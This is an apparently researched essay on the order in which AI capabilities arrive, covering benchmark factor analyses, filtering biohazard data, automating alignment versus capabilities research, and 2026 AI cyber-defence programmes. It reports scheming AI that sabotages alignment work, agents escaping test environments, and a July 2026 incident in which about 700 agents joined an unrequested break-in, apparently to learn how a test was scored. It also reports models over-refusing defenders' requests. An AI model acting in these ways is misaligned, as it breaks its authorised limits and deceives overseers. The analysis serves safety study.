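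Hammond's economics comes from the Solow model, a standard account of growth in which doubling both labour and capital doubles output. He accepts that capital will be the limit. If AI multiplied the workforce by ten while the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same, and capital's share of income was 30%, output would still rise about fivefold (10^0.7). Hammond suggests that thousands of years of economic history could be compressed into a couple of months. That seems much too fast, because the artificial workers would themselves need chips and electricity, which take time to supply.

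His claim about the order also depends on what people do with the first expert-level systems. Their owners might rent them out across the economy, as Hammond expects. They might instead use most of their limited chips for AI research, and superintelligence could then arrive while banks, courts and ministries still looked much as they do now, as in Forethought's silent path. This choice may matter more than which capability is technically harder to build.

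FAI's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) explains why Hammond thinks liberal governments would weaken. In the early 2000s, discussions of internet safety focused on direct harms such as identity theft, but the internet's effects on politics turned out to be larger, as in the Arab Spring. Hammond expects AI to follow the same pattern. He predicts that private organisations will adopt it faster than governments, and that constitutional rights will restrict what the state can do with it. For example, if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the American Constitution would still protect defendants from incriminating themselves, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of someone's face.

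Hammond also reports evidence that technology can strengthen the state. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American government from 1817 to 1905 and found that its bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor. AI would make monitoring easier still. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) therefore warns of two extremes, a despotic state with greatly improved surveillance and a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. This later version of the argument gives less guidance about order, because giving AI to governments early would help with the second danger but could worsen the first.

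The third part of FAI's *AI and Leviathan* presents a scenario in which, between 2024 and 2027, most material on the internet becomes synthetic and people lose their shared understanding of events. Hammond assumes that the American government changes little or not at all, so the scenario can't show that governments will fail to adapt. Like Forethought's three paths, it is an argument about how events might unfold. Neither author has measured how quickly AI weakens institutions, or how much weaker institutions would raise the risk from superintelligence.

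People may also react to AI capabilities before they arrive, so the timing of their expectations could matter as much as the timing of the capabilities. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which society slides gradually towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that superintelligence is close could cause major social conflict even if it is still decades away. Resistance might slow AI down, or weaken governments just when people need them to manage it.

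## How much of the order the technology itself fixes

People can choose only among the orders that the technology allows. If nobody tries to change the order, it depends mostly on which tasks AI systems learn most easily and how soon people can use the results. IFP's conditions for rapid progress (readable data, quick checking and fast deployment) are a good first guide to this default order.

### The default order

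Quick checking matters partly because it produces training data. A developer can have a model attempt a programming task thousands of times, run each attempt against a set of tests, and train the model to do more of what passed. If the tests take ten seconds per attempt, one machine can check about 3.2 million attempts in a year, whereas a laboratory bench can check only 26 compounds if each takes a chemist two weeks to make and test. More benches would help, but each needs staff and materials.

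AI can progress quickly even in experimental science when a model can learn from experiments that people have already run. IFP gives the example of protein design, which has large amounts of training data. Such differences between fields explain how AI can be ahead in a few places while most of the economy hardly uses it. IFP notes that only 5% of American businesses used AI in early 2024. By the end of that year, AI had contributed to a Nobel Prize in Chemistry and, according to Google, was writing over a quarter of the company's accepted code.

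The conditions can differ even between two uses of the same skill. An attack on software is easy to check, because the attacker either gets into the machine or doesn't. A repair is harder to check, because it has to block the attack without breaking anything else, and many old programs have no tests that would reveal such damage. From this difference alone, we would expect a model to learn to attack somewhat sooner than to repair.

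People created some of these conditions and can change them. Programmers can write the missing tests, and IFP says that many datasets remain out of reach only because of old regulations or because nobody can make money from them. Companies also help shape the default order by collecting training data for the tasks they hope customers will pay for.

### Why abilities rise together

A model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at programming and science too, which makes the order of abilities harder to change than if each needed its own data and training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks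 of different kinds.

Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variation, a single number per model is almost enough to reconstruct the whole table.

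Suppose there are *K* tests, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The first component then accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*

With twelve tests, the share is 1/12, or about 8%, if the tests are unrelated, and about 81% if their correlation is 0.79. A high share means less when there are few tests, because four unrelated tests would already give 25%.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that one component accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among 26 chat models. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used similar components to predict how models would perform on other tasks, including multi-step ones. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component accounted for about half of the variation in a more varied set of recent benchmarks.

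Researchers found the same pattern again in 2026. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied models released up to the end of 2025. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used a closely related method, found that one factor explained 75%.

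| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 2024 | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu, 2026 | 96 (some are one model at several settings) | 12 | 79% |

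Part of this shared factor reflects the passage of time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so any study that includes both will find high correlations. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the largest factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to all the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no drop. When Krakauer made a similar adjustment, the share fell from 90% to 77%. A strong common factor remained in both cases.

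Krakauer also reports that the factor may be weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length before answering. The later group contained just four models, and Krakauer calls results from such small samples provisional. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has one dominant factor, so it seems too early to say that AI's abilities are becoming less correlated.

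After accounting for the largest factor, Epoch AI found a second component, barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks that involve using software but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities, which suggests that a company's choices can shape what its models do best.

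Zhu tested whether the remaining differences help predict scores by hiding each benchmark in turn and estimating its scores from the other eleven. For tests meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This modest gain disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

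### How much choice a shared factor leaves

If there were only one underlying ability, developers could change when capabilities arrive but not their order. Each capability would need a certain level of general ability, and every developer would pass those levels in the same sequence. Attacks and repairs could still arrive years apart, but speeding up one would speed up the other.

High correlations do not prove that AI works this way. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and abilities rise together because customers want them all and developers pay for that work. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and the companies'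 heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

What matters for the order is how much of the effort put into one capability spills over into another. Suppose general progress adds 10 points a year to both attacking and repairing software. Attacks become reliable after 20 points and repairs after 25, so attacks arrive in two years and repairs in two and a half. Now suppose that extra work on repairs adds *s* points a year to repairing, and that a fraction *k* of this gain also goes to attacking. Repairs come first if:

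25/(10 + *s*) < 20/(10 + *ks*)

| Spillover to attacks (*k*) | Extra points a year needed for repairs to come first |
|---|---|
| None | More than 2.5 |
| 40% | More than 5 |
| 60% | More than 10 |
| 80% or higher | No amount is enough |

These numbers are invented, but they show how spillover limits a funder's ability to change the order. With no spillover, the funder needs to add only a quarter of the general rate of progress. At 60% spillover, the funder has to match that rate, and at 80% the money only makes attacks arrive sooner.

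The benchmark studies compare finished models, so none of them measures *k*. A shared factor of 80% is compatible with very little spillover if every developer works on everything. Measuring spillover requires changing what a model learns and then testing both abilities.

The correlations do show what tends to improve with general ability when developers train models in the usual way. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general ability. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge rose closely with it, with correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for computer security. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, fell slightly as models became more capable. Developers of these models, all from 2024 or earlier, got hazardous knowledge by default but had to work separately on resistance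 to misuse.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

A correlation of 0.88 does not by itself prove that a capable model must know dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it must by training models from scratch on text with such material removed.

The filter worked in two steps. A program first searched every document for a list of suspicious words, and passed more than 90% of the documents without further checks. A small AI model then checked the rest and selected which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version removed everything the word search caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

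Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions about facts related to biological threats. They first corrected the test, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they judged each possible answer separately, without showing the model the other options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

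O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the filtered knowledge through further training. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, a safeguard added after the main training often disappears after a few hundred more steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the competing safeguards could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

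This is good evidence that developers can separate at least one dangerous body of knowledge from general ability. The separation probably works because the knowledge consists largely of specific facts, and a model cannot easily work out the result of a laboratory experiment it has never read about. Attacking software depends more on a general skill. Even if a developer removed every published attack from the training data, the model might still learn to attack by reading patches, since a patch shows where the flaw was. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether anyone could separate the ability to attack software from the ability to repair it.

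The main weakness appears when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A user with a search tool could find such papers and give them to the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that this user could also read the papers, so the model would add little. That seems reasonable for a small model, but a more capable one might explain and combine papers that the user could not follow.

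Adding another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics, made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. None of the combinations stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. An attempt to strengthen the protection by teaching models false information about biology also failed, and often raised their test scores.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test the largest models. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original test, and did not try to match the best models of the same size. The test also measures factual knowledge, whereas making a weapon would require practical skills. If most developers filter, an open-weight model with this knowledge may arrive much later, but one capable developer who doesn't could bring the date forward again.

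A company that keeps its model on its own machines can use filtering more flexibly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. Vaccine researchers would then have the capability while the general public did not, which is a form of staged access.

### Will AI speed up capabilities research or safety research first?

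The order with the largest consequences may be inside AI research itself. If AI speeds up work on more capable systems before it speeds up work on controlling them, every later capability arrives with less preparation. Jan Wehner, in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, illustrates this with two imagined worlds:

- In World 1, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, but alignment research sees a similar speed-up only in 2032.
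- In World 2, AI solves key safety problems from 2030, while capabilities research has to wait for more compute and speeds up only in 2032.

In World 1, capabilities research runs at ten times the usual speed for two years, so it makes twenty years of progress while alignment research makes about two. In World 2, researchers have solved key safety problems before the most powerful systems exist.

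Wehner forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. He scored five areas of each kind of research on seven factors, from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning easiest to speed up. The scores combine his own judgement with ratings by three AI models. The table gives the averages for each group.

| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
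|---|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to check | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress depends on labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Work is routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies want to automate the work | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| AI systems are unlikely to sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Training data are available | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
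| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Scores for individual areas vary widely around the averages. Software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks is the easiest area to speed up, at 7.35, and alignment theory is the hardest, at 4.04. Improving pretraining methods scores only 5.37, because researchers need a great deal of compute to test their ideas. Testing models for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and designing ways to contain untrustworthy AI (5.78) both score higher. So even on Wehner's numbers, some safety work could speed up before some capabilities work.

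Almost the entire gap between safety research and capabilities research comes from how easy results are to check. If safety research scored as high on that factor, its average would rise to 6.39, against 6.45 for capabilities research. The forecast is less sensitive to the other assumptions. Wehner would have to more than double the weight on compute, from 2.5 to about 5.4, for safety research to catch up.

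A commenter on the forecast objected that task length will soon favour safety research. Once AI systems can reliably do a week's work, testing whether a new version is better may take weeks, which would slow capabilities research, while many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. This is plausible, but with Wehner's weights, giving every capabilities area the lowest possible score for task length would only shrink the gap from 1.24 to about 0.7.

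These calculations test only the arithmetic. The scores themselves are one person's estimates after about a week of work, and Wehner asks readers to take his conclusions lightly. He also warns that AI might speed up every area at almost the same time, in which case their order would matter much less. A strong shared factor would make such a simultaneous speedup likely.

### Why alignment research is hard to check

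Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains in more detail why checking might be the main obstacle. He sorts research by how people judge it:

- In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a clear measurement improved, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard.
- In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results, or whether a proof is correct.
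- In conceptual research, they have no decisive experiment or proof to rely on, and have to think about whether an argument is right.

Capabilities research has a lot of the first kind. Much alignment research is normal science, such as an experiment on whether a training method makes a model more honest, but some of it is conceptual. For example, researchers may need to judge whether an argument that a future system will be safe still holds when that system is far more capable than any they have tested. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker record on conceptual questions, where they often fail to agree at all.

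Wehner used Carlsmith's account when he chose his factors, so their agreement on this point is not independent confirmation. They also draw different conclusions from it. Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, because they could start with the parts that experiments can check. AI systems could then run many experiments on how to judge the conceptual work, such as having AI help people find errors in an argument or studying how models trained on checkable tasks behave on uncheckable ones.

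Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the fact that capabilities researchers face problems of this kind. Companies that want AI to do biology or engineering will have to learn to judge work they cannot easily check, and they have a strong commercial reason to try. But if AI automates capabilities research well before it automates the other sciences, developers could reach very powerful systems before anyone has learned to judge the difficult alignment work.

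The problem becomes harder if an AI system is scheming, meaning it secretly works against its developers to gain power. Such a system might sabotage alignment research or hold back its best ideas. Errors in ordinary research are usually accidental, and other researchers may notice them later, but a scheming system would choose errors that its supervisors were unlikely to notice. Carlsmith adds more ordinary difficulties, including the shortage of alignment experts and of good examples for models to learn from.

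### What the laboratories' own automation can tell us

Companies have published figures on how much of their work AI now does, but most of these concern programming. IFP reports that Claude wrote 80% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If researchers spent half their time writing code and AI did 80% of it instantly, they would save 40% of their time, and their research would go about 1.7 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.4)). For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to save 90% of the total time a project takes, including choosing questions, waiting for experiments and judging results.

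Both kinds of research also involve code, so a figure for code alone cannot show which kind is speeding up more. METR estimated in November 2026 that capability on well-specified tasks inside Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, which is closer to a measure of progress. That is well short of ten times, and the estimate covers the sort of task that is easiest to measure. Without a matching figure for alignment research, the estimate cannot show whether this is Wehner's World 1 or a world in which both kinds of research are going twice as fast.

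During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found flaws in their own restricted environments, which is at least one clear case of AI doing safety work. Wehner and Carlsmith would both expect AI to do this kind of work early, because the result is easy to check, since an agent either escapes or doesn't. The case provides almost no evidence about whether AI can do the conceptual work. Nobody has published how long people would have needed to find the same flaws.

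Older forecasts have the same limitation. Wehner cites a survey that treated AI research as a single activity, in which experts gave a 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that AI would make it three times faster by 2029. Asking researchers how much AI helps them is not a reliable substitute, because METR has found that people can be very wrong about this, as Wehner notes. He suggests repeated experiments that measure how much faster researchers in each area work with AI tools. These would test his forecast far better than company-wide figures can.

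Developers can act before those results exist. Wehner proposes that a company use each new model only for safety research for its first month, and that researchers turn more safety problems into ones with a clear measurement. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security research, is a shorter version of the one-month proposal. Those 14 days would equal almost five months of work at the old speed if a new model made safety research ten times faster, but only four weeks if it made the research twice as fast.

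## Whether defenders got AI hacking ability first

Computer security was already the most familiar example of why order matters, and in 2026 it also provided the clearest test so far. "Defenders first" can mean that models learn to repair software before they learn to attack it, or that defenders get a model before attackers do. The test covers only the second meaning, because developers could control who got the model first, but the leading models did not learn repair before attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the security skills of Claude Mythos Preview to a broader ability to understand and modify complex software, which is useful for both.

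### Who got the new models, and when

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to 12 launch partners (including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

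Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provided outside evidence that the model was unusual. One test simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version had also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the first network in 3 of 10.

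AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks the length of the security tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take to do them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models then beat that trend. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started each attempt already inside the network, so the results do not show how it would do against a well-guarded company.

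GPT-5.5's results show how short one company's lead can be, which matters for who gets access first. AISI dates both jumps to April. If Anthropic screens its customers and a rival with a similar model does not, criminals will go to the rival.

OpenAI had been screening customers since February through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks who users are and unlocks more capable models at higher levels of verification. In April it widened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (TNW's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*). On 1 September OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected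 systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced security features to a small group of testers (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, again to selected customers first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on 48.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor.

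Anthropic had meanwhile tried giving defenders a model's findings without access to the model itself. From August, business customers could have its newer Mythos 5 scan their code. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not ask the model to write an attack, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This is safer than giving customers full access to the model, and it can reach many more of them. But a defender often needs to know whether an attack would work before taking a hospital's system offline to repair it, and a fixed list of findings may not show that.

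Screening hinders some of the people it is meant to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had found that the leading models refused their requests. Some researchers complained that the limits on OpenAI's programme put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*).

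How serious that disadvantage is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short security tasks as models released four months before it, and got about as far on the simulated networks as a model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well than GLM-5.2 on the networks, but a long run cost about $1.19, compared with $85 on the closed models.

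AISI treats this lag as preparation time for defenders, but warns that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match the April jump. The closed models that GLM-5.2 equalled all came out before Mythos Preview.

### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, in the project's first weeks, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

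Organizations fixed flaws quickly when they found them in their own code. Businesses using a publicly available Claude model to scan their software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Patching open-source code took much longer because Anthropic had to check each finding and report it to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

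Anthropic gave three explanations in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some repairs appear without an announcement, so Anthropic's count of repairs was probably too low. Open-source maintainers also had more reports than they could handle. The 90-day period should have mattered less by November, at least for the flaws reported in spring. The table shows the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard for 2 November.

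| Stage for flaws in open-source software | Number | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

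Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws reported to them, or 12%, leaving 4,458 unpatched. Even if they made all those patches in the seven months after Glasswing began, they patched about 90 a month, and at that rate patching the rest would take more than four years. The backlog is probably less alarming than it looks, since many reports were recent and many flaws are minor.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, read the same record more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. That figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which seems to understate the repairs, because VulnCheck itself had traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic. VulnCheck also saw about 1,650 entries marked "duplicate" as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports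 waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the label is not evidence that anyone else found the flaw.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Maintainers must spend time rejecting bad reports, which an AI system can produce with little effort from its owner. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic has also sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who agreed to take them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and the rest were still undecided, according to VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

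The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also objects that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures whose details it withheld. AISI's tests are some evidence against his doubt about Mythos, although they measure whole attacks and set exercises more than the search for new flaws in real software. If Schneier is right about Mythos, restricting it gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic suggests, because attackers could have used other models.

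Later tools concentrate more on repair. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes agents in OpenAI's November products that trace a flaw through the code, draft a patch and test whether it blocks the attack. Engineers still review each patch before using it. OpenAI also searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers, and developed working attacks for 948 flaws. The effort reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The Vanguard USA, relaying the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners had patched everything OpenAI found, but Help Net Security says only that Mozilla fixed "many" of the 81 serious Firefox flaws in the same batch.

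### Why a flaw stays dangerous after somebody finds it

In the exposure formula given earlier, users are protected only once they have installed the patch. In 2026, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can install the update. If everyone installs it in that time, protection is in place about two months after the maintainer receives the report. If an open-weight model can find the same flaw four to seven months after Mythos Preview did, the exposure period depends on how long the finding waits to be checked and reported.

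| Wait before the maintainer gets a report | Exposure if open-weight models are 4 months behind | Exposure if they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 3 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |

So the head start was long enough only for the flaws that moved through the system quickly. Most of the 37,966 candidate flaws were still in the queue in November, seven months after Glasswing began, though some of them are surely false alarms.

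The calculation is too favorable to defenders in two ways. The average repair time counts only finished repairs, so it will rise if maintainers ever fix the 88% of reported flaws that have no patch. Many users also take far longer than 45 days to update. On the other hand, open-weight models may need more than seven months to match a jump as large as April's, which would give defenders more time.

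Publishing a patch also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anyone who has not updated is then exposed to a flaw that perhaps nobody else knew about before. Anthropic's security researchers write on the red.anthropic.com research page that a large fraction of real harm comes from flaws like these, which are already public but patched on only some devices. AI makes this worse if it shortens the time attackers need to turn a patch into an attack. A defender who finds and patches many flaws may therefore endanger the machines that don't get the patches, while protecting those that do.

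So far, VulnCheck has found evidence that attackers used only 2 of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that maintainers fixed the worst flaws in time, or that most of the attacks are still to come. All 442 have public records and many have already been repaired, so they are weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that remain secret.

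### What governments contributed

The most substantial public contribution, the AI Cyber Challenge, came before Mythos existed. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws so they could score the results, and gave more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one. DARPA reported that in the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The winners received $4 million, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

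The prize is a good example of a government paying for the defensive part of a skill that attackers and defenders share. Eight months before Glasswing, it rewarded the step that later proved hardest for the market and the laboratories. It could not test whether real maintainers would accept a machine's patches or whether users would install them. Planted flaws also have known answers, which makes repairs much easier to check.

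Governments tested models and also used them to find security flaws. AISI's results showed the public how capable the restricted models were when few outsiders could try them, and AISI had models search its own cloud systems for mistakes (AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's internet routers. The team then checked that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports both cases. It is promotional, but outsiders can verify published fixes.

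Governments had much less influence over who got access. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and OpenAI set the terms of its own programme. Anthropic said in its announcement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, that it had discussed Mythos Preview with American officials. Yet that same week an appeals court let the Pentagon keep blacklisting the company over a dispute about autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing to Defend Against AI Cyberthreats* (2026)). All twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and TNW reports that Europe got access to Mythos only after a standoff. A company may know better than a ministry who maintains important code, but it also has reasons to favour its customers and business partners, and nobody elected it to decide which countries' hospitals get repaired software first.

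### Attacks that staged access did not prevent

Attackers were using AI well before April 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group used a product on general sale, so it didn't need a stolen or open-weight model. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google later confirmed the first case of real attackers using AI to develop an attack on an unpatched flaw. Although defenders got Mythos-level ability first, they were not the first to get useful help from AI.

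The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, was a different sort of problem because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. They broke into the site from a test environment while pursuing a task the company had set them (Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack without being asked to, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

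Staged access could not have prevented this, because it controls which customers receive a model, and the developer was running these agents itself. The relevant date was the first of the four, when the capability existed only in the laboratory. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were involved, and vetted defenders got the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber only in August, about a month after the breach. Anthropic also disclosed in July that three of its models had reached real organisations during badly configured tests.

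OpenAI responded with the training pauses described earlier and with changes to its models. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a user has authorised, and tested it by placing a tempting service just outside them. The model left the service alone in 99.93% of tests, and in all of them when it had safety instructions. That is reassuring for a single agent but less so for a large group. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.07% chance of straying, the chance of at least one straying would be 1 − 0.9993^1200, or about 57%. The agents in July also influenced one another, so assuming independence may be too generous. Laboratories need secure test environments regardless of which customers they give access to first.

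### Whether accelerating defence is enough

Evidence from the first year supports IFP's claim that accelerating defence "may be sufficient" in computer security, but only for finding flaws. Defenders with early access found flaws faster than anyone had before, and firms that owned their code often repaired them within weeks. For open-source software, and for everyone who is slow to install updates, defence improved much more slowly than the models did.

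The events of 2026 are also not a clean test of IFP's claim. Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders a head start by withholding their models' strongest abilities from everyone else, which also held back attackers. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, criminals could have searched the same programs for flaws while maintainers were still reading their first reports. Acceleration alone might then have gone badly, at least for a year or two. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, because developers will catch flaws before releasing code, but it considers the period when flaws are found quickly and fixed slowly to be dangerous.

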